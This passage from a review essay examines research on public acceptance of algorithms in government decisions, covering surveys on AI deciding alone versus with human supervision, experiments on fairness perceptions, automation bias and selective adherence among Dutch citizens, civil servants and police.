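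This is a large experiment on a real government task, but giving an official discretion changes several things at once. An official who may depart from the algorithm can make exceptions for unusual families and correct errors, and he also gives people someone to blame. To isolate the effect of understanding unusual cases, researchers could give every official the same power to correct errors and vary only whether he may make exceptions to a rule that the program has applied correctly.

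The Norwegian participants mentioned exceptions. One worried that officials would trust the system too much and decide "with too little discretion". Another looked at the mock-up's chart of how age groups affected the prediction and feared that the agency would put people "in these boxes".

The drone experiment offers indirect evidence about respect. Tolmeijer and colleagues let participants mark any trait on the trust scale as "does not fit". On average, about 121 participants did so for each moral trait when they judged the AI, and about 45 when they judged the human. So more than a quarter of participants thought a word such as "sincere" made no sense for an AI. The averages for moral trust exclude these answers, so the half-point gap probably understates how differently people saw the two. Demir, Rose and colleagues also found that people thought an AI judge treated those before the court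 less fairly than a human judge did. Both studies measured a perceived lack of moral qualities, but neither tested whether this is why people insist on a human.

Some people object to discretion, and two of the 20 Norwegians would have preferred to remove the humans. One explained that people who are "very pushy and begging" may get more from a case handler, while those with real problems sometimes ask for little, so relying on the AI would be fairer than rewarding "yelling or crying". Yurrita, Draws and colleagues found the same conflict between accounting for personal circumstances and treating everyone by the same procedure in the comments on their loan experiment, *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023). Because room for exceptions attracts some people and repels others, their reactions partly cancel out in an average effect like the Finnish one.

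### Citizens keep control and can object

In a democracy, voters elect a parliament, the parliament instructs ministers, and ministers instruct officials. At each step, those above can question or replace those below. An algorithm can weaken this control even if it works well. An agency's managers may not understand how it reaches its results, and they may be unable to switch it off once they have dismissed the caseworkers who used to do the job. A voter who is concerned about losing this control could object to an algorithm without expecting it to treat anyone badly.

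Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr show in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that people's satisfaction with a service and their sense of control can move in opposite directions. The 1,198 British participants, who took part by May 2025, read about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In the human version of the welfare text, officials take four to six weeks to process a standard claim and sometimes overlook documents. In the AI version, a system checks claims in days, applies the same criteria to all applicants and leaves more money for benefits.

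Trust in government was half a point higher among those who read about the AI (3.71 against 3.21). They also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This was measured by agreement that the country is losing control over important government decisions, and that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. So a faster service can increase trust in government while making citizens feel more powerless, and that feeling may not show up in good performance figures.

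Wuttke and colleagues did not vary the algorithm's role, so their results can't show whether participants would have felt more in control if an official had kept the final say. The EU budget experiment of 2019 comes closer to testing this, since scores for citizens' influence were even lower when politicians could not rewrite the AI's draft.

Another form of control is the power to challenge a decision about oneself. In the loan experiment, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues varied this separately from human oversight. Their 267 participants judged high- or low-stakes loan applications in which the applicant might or might not get an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* reports no evidence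 that human oversight had an effect. The sample is small for a design with this many variations, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of oversight.

If the loan results carry over to government, some people who ask for a human in the process may really want a way to object. The Norwegian interviews support this interpretation. Several participants associated the case handler with being able to dispute a decision, and one asked about a process without a human, "Where should I complain to?" Another saw no drawback to the model as long as people could still ask for a meeting themselves.

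An agency could meet these wishes without involving a caseworker in every decision. The program could decide each case, and the decision letter could give a telephone number for an official with the power to grant the benefit. A human would then have the final say only in disputed cases. This would not satisfy everyone. In a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, American job seekers valued a human review after a rejection only about half as much as a human who decides from the start. An appeal also takes time and confidence, which people who live on a disability benefit may not have.

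### Those who live under a decision should make it

Members of parliament pay the taxes they vote for and obey the laws they pass, while an AI does neither. People who live with the consequences of their decisions have a motive to take care and, more fundamentally, belong to the community they make rules for. On this view, an AI parliament would be wrong even if it passed better laws, just as rule by a wise foreign power would be.

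The argument supports being ruled by one's fellow citizens more than it supports having a human in the loop, so it suits parliaments better than benefit offices. The caseworker who refuses the warehouse worker's claim is her fellow citizen, but his salary stays the same and he doesn't live with the consequences of his decision. Followed strictly, the principle would give the final say to the worker herself, or to a panel of people who depend on the benefit, and not to an official.

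The link between this principle and the wish for a human final say is mostly speculation, because the experiments that compare humans with algorithms do not vary whether the decider will share the consequences. The principle is consistent with the 2026 Global Dialogue, in which many participants wanted to make community decisions themselves. But they didn't say why, and people may like to decide for themselves simply because they expect to get their way.

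The Chinese experiment on accountability similarly varied who supervised an AI-assisted welfare decision. Participants trusted the arrangement most when citizens supervised it, but the effects were again small: 0.09 standard deviations higher than with political leaders and 0.13 higher than with experts. The researchers had predicted that experts would be trusted more than citizens because they understand the technology better. Afterwards, they suggested that people in China may see experts as close to the government, so the preference for citizens might not appear elsewhere. The citizens in this experiment also only oversaw the decision and did not make it.

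People affected by a decision do at least judge it differently from others. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 987 Americans, a fifth of whom said they were welfare claimants. Participants chose between a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a claim, and an AI that would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject between 5 and 30 percent more claims. Among participants who answered from their own point of view, claimants were more averse to the AI than non-claimants.

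A government that asked only the general public would thus overestimate how willing claimants are to let the AI decide their claims, which is a good reason to consult claimants too. Claimants may be less willing simply because the AI always made more wrongful rejections, which they would suffer. Their reluctance therefore doesn't show that they think people in their position should make the decisions. The researchers also describe their American analysis, which they had not registered in advance, as exploratory.

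### Is it only a matter of accuracy?

People may want a human to keep the final say only because they think the algorithm makes more mistakes than a human would. When they talk about dignity and control, they may be expressing that doubt. If so, the preference should disappear once they accept that the algorithm is at least as accurate.

Accuracy matters a lot to people. In the British visa experiment of 2019, raising it from 80 to 99 percent increased support far more than giving officials three-quarters of the decision. The American welfare survey can be used to estimate how much accuracy people would trade for speed. It varied the waiting time and the error rate over six equal steps each, of one week and five percentage points. A step in accuracy had about twice the effect of a step in speed (0.40 against 0.19), so one week was worth 0.19 ÷ 0.40 × 5, or about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy.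 At that rate, people would like an AI that saves six weeks as much as one that saves one week, even if its rate of wrongful rejections were about 12 percentage points higher.

But people still prefer a human when accuracy is equal. Wang and colleagues told their job seekers how often each hiring system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and set that rate at random, independently of who made the decision. The gain of almost 29 points for a human decider therefore comes from comparing systems with the same error rates on average. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected about the same accuracy from a computer as from a human, but still found the computer less fair.

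Some people prefer a human even when they accept that the algorithm is better. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations* (2021) reviews earlier research in which participants still preferred the human after a direct comparison with an algorithm that made better decisions. They mostly favoured human advisers they regarded as experts, even when those experts did worse. Some participants in the 2026 Global Dialogue would likewise bar AI from sentencing even if it were more accurate. In the drone experiment, participants thought the AI was more capable but less moral, which shows how people can consider an algorithm better at a task and still prefer a human.

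In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 question about medical scans, hardly anyone wanted the AI to work alone, even though the question described it as more accurate than a human. The popular choice was a combination of AI and human, which is compatible with the accuracy explanation, since someone who cares only about accuracy could believe that two readers miss less than one. The 14 percent who wanted a human alone are clearer evidence against that explanation, provided they believed that the AI was more accurate.

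One problem with all these studies is that respondents who read that an algorithm is right, say, 99 percent of the time may assume the true figure is lower. It is harder to rule out that people accept the average but doubt that it applies to them. Suppose the benefit program is right about 95 percent of all claims and the caseworker about 90 percent, but for unusual claims the program is right only 70 percent of the time and the caseworker 85 percent. If the worker with the brother considers her own claim unusual, accuracy alone is a reason for her to choose the caseworker, even though she knows that the program makes fewer mistakes overall. According to the Covid study's review, people also reject algorithms more as a situation becomes more uncertain, which is what one would expect if many of them reason like her.

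When people expect an algorithm to be wrong about them, their wish for accuracy is hard to separate from their wish for someone who understands an unusual case. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving respondents separate error rates for ordinary and unusual claims, and telling some of them that the algorithm is better than a human at both. The existing evidence rules out the simple explanation that people want a human because they think the algorithm is worse on average. It does not yet show how many want one because they expect the algorithm to be wrong in their own case.

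## When more people accept an algorithm that decides alone

In 2024, fewer than 2 percent of British respondents to a European survey favoured letting an AI decide about parole without human supervision. In autumn 2025, 41 percent of young American voters said in a poll that they would let an AI control most public policy. The two questions differed in the decision at stake, the people the AI would replace and the answers offered, and young Americans may also be keener on AI than the British.

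### The kind of decision

The British figure comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), part of a yearly series on what Europeans think about technology. IE, a private university in Spain, surveyed 3,006 adults in ten countries through online panels, with samples balanced by age, gender, region and education. The fieldwork took place before 21 October 2024, when Davies (2024) reported the results for Euronews. For each of six government decisions, respondents could favour full automation, favour using AI with "some human supervision", or be against.

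| Decision | AI alone | AI with some human supervision | Against | AI alone, as a share of everyone who accepts AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% | 31% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% | 29% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% | 25% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 21% |
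| Assessing eligibility for an immigration visa | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% | 20% |
| Determining eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% | 22% |

Three times as many people would let an AI match job seekers with vacancies on its own as would let it decide parole on its own. Much of the difference is because far fewer people want any AI in parole decisions. Among those who accept AI, the share who would let it work unsupervised varies only from 20 to 31 percent, depending on the decision. The kind of decision therefore seems to have more effect on whether people accept AI than on whether they want a person to supervise it.

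The top two rows may also overstate support for algorithms that decide alone. A job seeker, unlike a prisoner refused parole, can ignore a bad suggestion, and the employer still chooses whom to hire. An AI that matches people with vacancies "fully automatically" may therefore decide very little.

American workers showed much the same pattern when they answered similar questions in February 2023, before taking part in a field experiment. They were most opposed to replacing officials with algorithms in decisions that punish people. They were more open to it in decisions that help people, especially decisions about groups or places, such as where to put street lighting, rather than about individuals.

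Acceptance varies about as much between countries as between decisions. Only 5 percent of British respondents would let an AI settle welfare claims alone, compared with 22 percent of Romanian respondents. Romanians were at least as willing to let an AI settle welfare claims alone as the British were to let it match people with jobs (16 percent). Even for these six uses, 86.5 percent of all respondents wanted governments to get citizens' approval first.

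IE University also reports that 96 percent of the 47 public servants who responded would let AI match job seekers without supervision. This figure deserves little weight because the sample is so small and no more than 42 percent of respondents would automate any of the other five tasks.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, asked online panels in the UK and Japan to rate "AI performing simple routine tasks in public administration" and "AI performing complex tasks in public administration". They ran the survey in November 2024, the same month as their questions about parliament, and used the same scale from 1 to 5. They analysed the answers of 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents.

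| Country | Simple routine tasks | Complex tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.72 | 2.23 | 0.49 |
| Japan | 3.08 | 2.75 | 0.33 |

The falls equal roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the UK and 0.3 in Japan, similar to the falls in fairness and approval ratings when AI decided alone in the EU budget experiment. Pickering and colleagues describe people in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine administration. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, the averages support this description only for Japan, and only barely.

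Neither question mentions who has the final say. An AI that "performs a complex task" could write an assessment for a caseworker or issue a refusal on its own, so the ratings don't distinguish support for AI that advises from support for AI that decides. The simple tasks may not involve a decision. Pickering and colleagues give data entry and scheduling as examples, although the question offered none.

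Support varied more with general attitudes to AI than with the complexity of the task. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications. In the UK, each extra point of agreement went with 0.36 points more support for simple tasks and 0.23 for complex ones, after adjusting for age, education, trust and other attitudes. Two people four points apart on AI's benefits would differ by about 1.4 points in their support for simple tasks, almost three times the gap between simple and complex tasks. This is a correlation, and it is rather unsurprising because people who find AI useful will usually support using it.

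*The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) reports two experiments, from 2020 or earlier, that varied both the algorithm's role and the complexity of the decision. In them, 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees judged decisions that managers make about staff. Université Laval's French-language summary, *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, gives setting a daily allowance as an example of a simple decision and appraising an employee's performance as an example of a complex one. Each Dutch participant judged a simple and a complex case with the algorithm in the same role, while the British participants judged every role.

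Participants rated how fair the procedure was, regardless of its result. For simple decisions, they thought an algorithm was fairer than a manager because they saw managers as subjective and biased. For complex decisions, they preferred a manager, with or without an algorithm, to an algorithm alone. One reason, according to Université Laval, is managers' emotional intelligence. Even for simple decisions, though, participants liked having a manager confirm the algorithm's result.

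This is one of the clearer cases in which an algorithm deciding alone does better than a human, but the samples are small. If the Dutch participants were divided among three arrangements, each group had about 36 people, and only differences of about half a standard deviation or more would have been statistically significant. The participants were office and customer-service staff judging how their own employers might treat them, so citizens dealing with an agency may judge differently.

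The examples differ in their stakes as well as their complexity. An allowance can come straight from a table and does little harm if it is wrong, while a bad appraisal can damage a career. Université Laval notes that the experiments did not separate technical difficulty from difficulty over values. Researchers could separate the two by adding a task such as predicting which bridge will need repairs first, which is technically hard but raises few questions of value.

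Other evidence suggests that a task's complexity is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether people will let an algorithm decide alone. A tax return can be more complicated than a parole file, yet twice as many Europeans would let an AI process the tax return alone. Ingrams and colleagues (2021, cited in Pickering and colleagues) found that people did not necessarily reject AI more strongly for complex tasks than for simple ones. In the British parking permit experiment, people weakly preferred a small human share in the decision, which suggests that they can even see officials' discretion as a drawback. The European figures fit better with the idea that acceptance depends on how much an unfavourable decision can harm a particular person, but no experiment here varied that harm while keeping the difficulty of the task constant.

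### Who would otherwise decide

People may be more willing to let an algorithm replace an official they distrust than one they trust. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel tested this in *Ad Machina*, asking about 2,500 people in the United States in summer 2024 whether they would support AI setting the base interest rate, which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, currently sets.

Jerome Powell, who chaired the bank at the time of the experiment, was first appointed by Donald Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by Joe Biden, a Democrat. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some respondents that a president of their own party had appointed Powell and others that a president of the other party had, while keeping the person and the job the same.

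Support for handing the decision to an AI was higher when respondents read that the other party's president had appointed Powell than when they read that their own party's president had. *Ad Machina* puts the effect at "over 45%", but only for people whose belief about Powell's party changed because of the text. This estimate, called a complier average causal effect, is the difference between the two whole groups divided by the share of respondents whose belief the text changed.

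Suppose, using invented figures, that support is 9 percentage points higher in the group that read about the other party, but that the text changed how only one in five respondents saw Powell. If the text affected support only by changing that perception, its effect on those respondents is 9 ÷ 0.2 = 45 points. The difference across all respondents must be smaller than the reported effect unless the text changed everyone's perception.

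The result does not show that most opponents of an incumbent would prefer the AI. The summary of *Ad Machina* reports a 45 percent increase but not the level of support in either group. If the increase is relative, support could have risen from 20 to 29 percent or from 40 to 58 percent. An increase of 45 percentage points would produce a majority from almost any starting level, but only among the people whose perception changed, and they may be a minority of the other party's supporters.

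Respondents judged whether AI should make the decision, so the experiment measures support for a sovereign role rather than for advice. Setting interest rates also suits a computer unusually well, because the rate is a single number, economists already use models to choose it, and voters don't choose the person who sets it. Partisans might be less willing to let an algorithm replace a judge or an immigration officer, even if the other side had appointed that official.

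The finding fits the American experiment in which the fairness gap between human and computer disappeared for policing, possibly because participants had a low opinion of the police. It seems harder to reconcile with the survey by Pickering and colleagues, in which people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI in administration. In the UK, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks and 0.10 points more in complex ones, though these links roughly halved once the analysis included attitudes to AI.

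The two results may be compatible because the studies asked about different uses of AI. Pickering and colleagues asked about AI in public administration, which the government would buy and run, so people who distrust the government have reason to distrust the AI too. *Ad Machina* asked about an AI that takes the decision away from a person associated with one party, so distrust of that person is a reason to prefer the AI. A minister who presents a benefits algorithm as the government's own project can expect people who distrust the government to distrust the algorithm. Presenting it as a way to keep politicians out of benefit decisions might lead more of those people to prefer it.

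Support that depends on who is in office may not last, because an election would give the winners' supporters a new reason to want humans in charge and the losers' supporters a new reason to prefer the algorithm. Among the workers surveyed in February 2023, Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in their views on algorithms in public policy. In the United States, support may therefore depend more on the party of the official being replaced than on the respondent's own party.

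### How the question is put

The 41 percent figure comes from *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, by the American polling company Rasmussen Reports. The company and the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank that sponsored the poll, surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025.

Survey respondents judged a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. 41 percent supported it, 49 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 35 percent strongly against and 21 percent strongly in favour. Men were more supportive (46 percent) than women (37 percent).

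Two further proposals got slightly less support, with 56 percent against each. An AI that determines the rights of individuals and families had 36 percent in favour. An AI that controls the world's largest militaries had 35 percent in favour, although that question stated a benefit, fewer deaths in war. Rasmussen Reports presents the answers about rights as willingness to replace the Constitution and the Supreme Court, but the proposal, as the company describes it, mentions neither.

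IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported a similar result in 2019. A quarter of respondents would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, rising to about a third in the Netherlands, Germany and the UK. Quartz reported that the university had polled 2,500 adults in January. Quartz wrote that the AI would "guide" decisions, while the university wrote "make". An AI that guides decisions could be an adviser, so the role that the 25 percent accepted depends on which verb the question used.

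According to NBC Washington, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour, with the highest support in Spain, at 66 percent. In the UK, 69 percent were against. Outside Europe, 75 percent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 percent of Americans opposed it.

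An AI with some of the seats in parliament would have only some of the votes, which is a co-decision role. IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, makes it sound as if AI would replace human parliaments entirely. The question also combined reducing the number of politicians with giving their seats to an AI, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes.

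The 2024 survey described an app that uses a person's political opinions to suggest candidates, then asked whether respondents would trust it to vote for them. The app's role changes from advising to deciding within two sentences. About a fifth of respondents said yes, ranging from 35 percent of those aged 18 to 24 to 9 percent of those aged 65 or over.

In October 2025, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) offered a choice between a flawless AI boss and a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes. It asked no comparable question about government, and this was the nearest one.

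| Sponsor | Fieldwork | Sample | Proposal | In favour | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE University | January 2019 | 2,500 European adults | AI rather than politicians makes important national decisions | 25% | Politicians |
| IE University | 2021 or shortly before | 2,769 people in 11 countries | Fewer members of parliament, with an AI in their seats | 51% of Europeans | Against |
| IE University | 2024 | 3,006 adults in ten European countries | An AI app votes for the respondent | 21% | No |
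| IE University | October 2025 | 3,010 adults in ten European countries | A flawless AI boss instead of a fallible human one | 10% | Human boss |
| Heartland Institute | October–November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | AI controls most public policy instead of most lawmakers | 41% | Oppose, not sure |

IE University's figures of 25, 51, 21 and 10 percent are answers to four different questions, asked in partly different sets of countries, so they do not form a trend. The university says it writes new questions every year and repeats only one, about laws that limit automation to save jobs.

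None of these questions let respondents choose an AI that advises while humans decide. People who preferred that option had to choose between full control by the AI and full control by humans, so their second choice was treated as their opinion of AI. A hypothetical group of 100 people shows how much this can matter.

| Order of preference, best first | People | Answer to "Should AI decide instead of humans?" | Choice among all three |
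|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides, AI advises, humans alone | 8 | Support | AI decides |
| AI advises, AI decides, humans alone | 33 | Support | AI advises |
| AI advises, humans alone, AI decides | 40 | Oppose | AI advises |
| Humans alone, AI advises, AI decides | 19 | Oppose | Humans alone |

In the two-way question, 41 people support an AI that decides. When the same people, with the same opinions, can choose among all three arrangements, only 8 choose an AI that decides and 73 choose one that advises.

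Real surveys show a similar contrast, though less clearly. In 2021, IE University found that a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a civil servant for decisions about their welfare payments or work visas. In 2024, when respondents could also choose AI with human supervision, 12 percent wanted fully automatic welfare decisions and 10 percent fully automatic visa decisions. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys and the wording changed in other ways, so the extra option may explain only part of the difference. A pollster could isolate the option's effect by offering it to a random half of respondents in one survey.

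When a question offers no middle option, people who want a mixture of human and AI have to choose one, and those who like the human better choose the human. Leaving out the middle option therefore doesn't always inflate support for AI. This probably happened with the question about bosses, where 90% of Europeans preferred a human boss who makes mistakes to an AI described as flawless. Most people know a boss they find acceptable, but "most human lawmakers" are easy to reject as a group. The answers therefore depend heavily on how people feel about whoever the AI would replace.

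Both sponsors have interpreted their results as a sign of distrust in institutions. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's research centre in 2019, linked the 25 percent to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute attributes the American result to younger people's disillusionment with traditional institutions. This explanation is plausible, and *Ad Machina* gives it some experimental support, but the published poll results do not show that the people who supported AI were the most disillusioned.

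The Heartland poll shows that a large minority of young American voters will say yes to a proposal as radical as AI rule when the alternative is the present system. It doesn't show that AI rule is their favourite arrangement, that they would vote for it, or that they would object to humans keeping the final say. In the Global Dialogue of 2026, for example, 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but only 3.7 percent wanted it to decide for them. The 49 percent who opposed the Heartland proposal may still accept AI advice.

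The poll also included no voters over 39, who may well be less keen, so its results should not be quoted as the opinion of Americans in general. NBC Washington reported that in Europe, over 60 percent of people aged 25 to 34 supported giving parliamentary seats to an AI, while most of those over 55 did not think it was a good idea.

### Knowledge and experience

Many officials expect people to accept algorithms once they get used to them. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested this by giving people an algorithm as a boss. The researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk to do paid tasks, and 1,502 completed the final survey. ChatGPT was then a few months old, and 15 percent of participants were familiar with it.

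Participants first said how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps, approving visas and placing police patrols. Because the question said "instead of", it measured support for AI decisions rather than AI advice. Participants could then apply for two further tasks. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly suited people who are "good at seeing the bigger picture".

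Three days later, each participant learned which task they would get. Some read that an algorithm had chosen their task, others that a member of the team had. In each group, some got the well-paid task and some did not. The researchers had assigned everyone at random, and the work was the same in both tasks. Participants read eight short comments by experts and judged how positive each one was. Some participants read comments that were mostly favourable to AI, others read mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest read comments about fashion.

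Four to seven days after the task, an apparently unrelated employer again asked participants about algorithms in public policy. Those who had worked for the algorithm answered almost exactly like those who had worked for a human. Whether the algorithm had given them the better or the worse task made no detectable difference.

Almost three-quarters of the workers assigned by the algorithm correctly remembered that it had assigned them, and some complained about it in their comments, including one who wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". They were also less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. But they apparently did not connect this experience with who should decide about parole or food stamps.

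A task worth a few dollars matters much less to a person than losing a disability benefit. The researchers suggest that an encounter with an algorithm in government, such as a refused visa, might influence opinions about government more. But such an encounter can change people's minds only if they know an algorithm was involved. In IE University's 2024 survey, 61 percent of Europeans did not know that their government used AI to deliver public services.

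Participants who read favourable comments about AI supported algorithms in public policy more than those who read about fashion. The average shift was small, about 0.04 points on an index combining eight policies, but it was larger for some of them. Favourable comments added 12 percentage points to support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and unfavourable comments reduced that support by 8 points.

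Even people who were sceptical at first became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and people who were initially supportive became less so after reading unfavourable ones. When asked which comment had persuaded them most, 26 percent of those who read favourable comments named one about AI's accuracy, while only 7 percent named the comment that emotion and tiredness can make human judgements inconsistent. These readers seem to have been persuaded more by AI's strengths than by human weaknesses.

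The comments had little effect on opinions about parole and restraining orders, where support was already lowest. A government that publicises the benefits of its algorithms might therefore persuade more people to accept automated building inspections but change few minds about automated parole decisions.

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, gave people much more information and time to discuss it. They held a deliberative poll in Norway, in which ordinary citizens read about an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The two events took place in June and September 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT (supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, 2024). The study covered 207 people, 118 who deliberated and 89 in a control group.

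Participants considered three uses of AI: settling refugees around the country, choosing which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work, and deciding who should get parole. They rated their support from 1 ("oppose very strongly") to 7 ("support very strongly").

| Use of AI | Deliberation group, before | Deliberation group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after | Extra rise with deliberation |
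|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.97 |

Support rose by almost a full point for all three uses, while the control group hardly changed. The last column shows how much more it rose in the deliberation group than in the control group, which equals between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. Average support for AI in parole decisions moved from below the midpoint of 4 to above it. But parole remained the least popular of the three, and the gap between parole and refugees was as wide after the discussions as before. (A regression table in the supplement gives slightly different estimates and seems to have swapped the labels for refugees and parole, judging by the starting levels.)

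The two experiments' results also differ most on parole, where the American comments had little effect. The Norwegians had far more opportunity to learn how such a system would work and to put their worries to experts. They may also have had a smaller role for AI in mind. The Americans rated an algorithm that decides instead of a human, while the Norwegians rated "the use of artificial intelligence when deciding" who gets parole. That wording covers both a risk score given to a parole board and a computer that grants parole by itself, so the Norwegian poll measures support for AI in some unspecified role. Learning more might make people happier with AI advice but not with AI decisions.

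The Norwegian participants were also unusual. Arnesen and colleagues drew a random sample of 24,001 people, but fewer than one in a hundred took part. Of the participants, 61 percent had higher education, compared with 36 percent of those who did not take part. People willing to spend a day discussing algorithms may be easier to persuade with information than others.

Learning about AI does not always make people more favourable to it. The American workers' opinions shifted to match the comments, whether positive or negative, and researchers seldom choose the information that reaches the public outside an experiment. In Switzerland, more people rejected any role for AI in 2023 than in 2022, as ChatGPT was making the technology familiar.

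## Whether the human's final say works as people expect

Many people who would not let an algorithm decide alone accept it once a human keeps the final say. The surveys behind that finding seldom specify how long the human looks at each case, what information he has, or what happens to him if he keeps disagreeing with the program. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of software for people who supervise AI systems, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to judge it, self-control and fitting intentions. The warehouse worker's caseworker would therefore need permission to overturn a refusal, access to her medical file, the ability to stay alert late in the afternoon, and more interest in getting her claim right than in clearing the queue. The survey wording "a human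 makes the final decision" covers only the first of these conditions.

A caseworker can have the final say and still let down the worker whose case he is deciding. He may follow the program even when her file contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The program then comes close to making the decision, though it was only meant to advise. He may instead show *selective adherence*, following the program when it confirms what he already believes about people like her and ignoring it when it doesn't. This leaves his prejudices in place and adds a number that seems to support them.

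### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for both problems in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*. Their participants played members of a Dutch school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Ordinary citizens do make decisions like this, since real boards include volunteers such as parents. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

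The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed written assessment, while a colleague with a better score had the negative one. The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the 4.

| Participants | Fieldwork | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
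| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Participants did not defer to the algorithm in any of the three experiments. Citizens followed it about as rarely as they followed human experts, and civil servants followed it less often. Someone choosing at random would have dismissed the teacher who scored 4 a third of the time, so most participants clearly gave more weight to the written assessment.

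However, the task made it easy to resist the algorithm. The contradicting evidence appeared next to the score, and participants had only three teachers to consider and no queue of cases waiting. A caseworker usually has to look for evidence that a program is wrong, and failing to look is a large part of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that officials may defer more after years of working with a system that is usually right, as pilots do.

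The second and third experiments tested for selective adherence by giving some participants a version in which the teacher with the 4 had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. The analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants and source of the score | Dismissed the teacher with the 4: Dutch name | Dismissed the teacher with the 4: Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
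| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The evidence is not strong, because the difference passes the usual 5 percent test only in a one-sided version, which looks just for an effect in the predicted direction. Most of the difference also comes from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. The gap was a single percentage point among those who had an algorithm's score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people use both kinds of advice selectively, since the two gaps do not differ significantly. But the experiment provides little evidence that an algorithm makes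 the problem worse, and it was too small to show whether an algorithm reduces it.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part just after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a self-learning system, with nationality among its criteria, to flag applications that looked risky, which officials then checked by hand. These checks failed to protect families, most of them with dual nationality, who were wrongly accused of fraud and had to repay as much as tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

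A third of the civil servants brought up the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but accept that people on a government-run panel may also have wanted to look unprejudiced. Without answers from civil servants before the scandal, nobody can tell how much of the difference between them and the citizens it explains, or whether the alertness lasted.

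### Officials who trust their own judgment more

Dutch police officers showed a milder form of selective use. Between May and June 2021, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) asked 124 officers where they would wait for a fleeing suspect. A mock AI system recommended one of two places. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to take the motorway, so only the place near the motorway matched their professional judgment.

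Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.4 points more, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it matched their judgment, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Advice that went against their judgment still scored between 4.7 and 5.0 on average, above the midpoint of 4. These averages are less stark than Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference.

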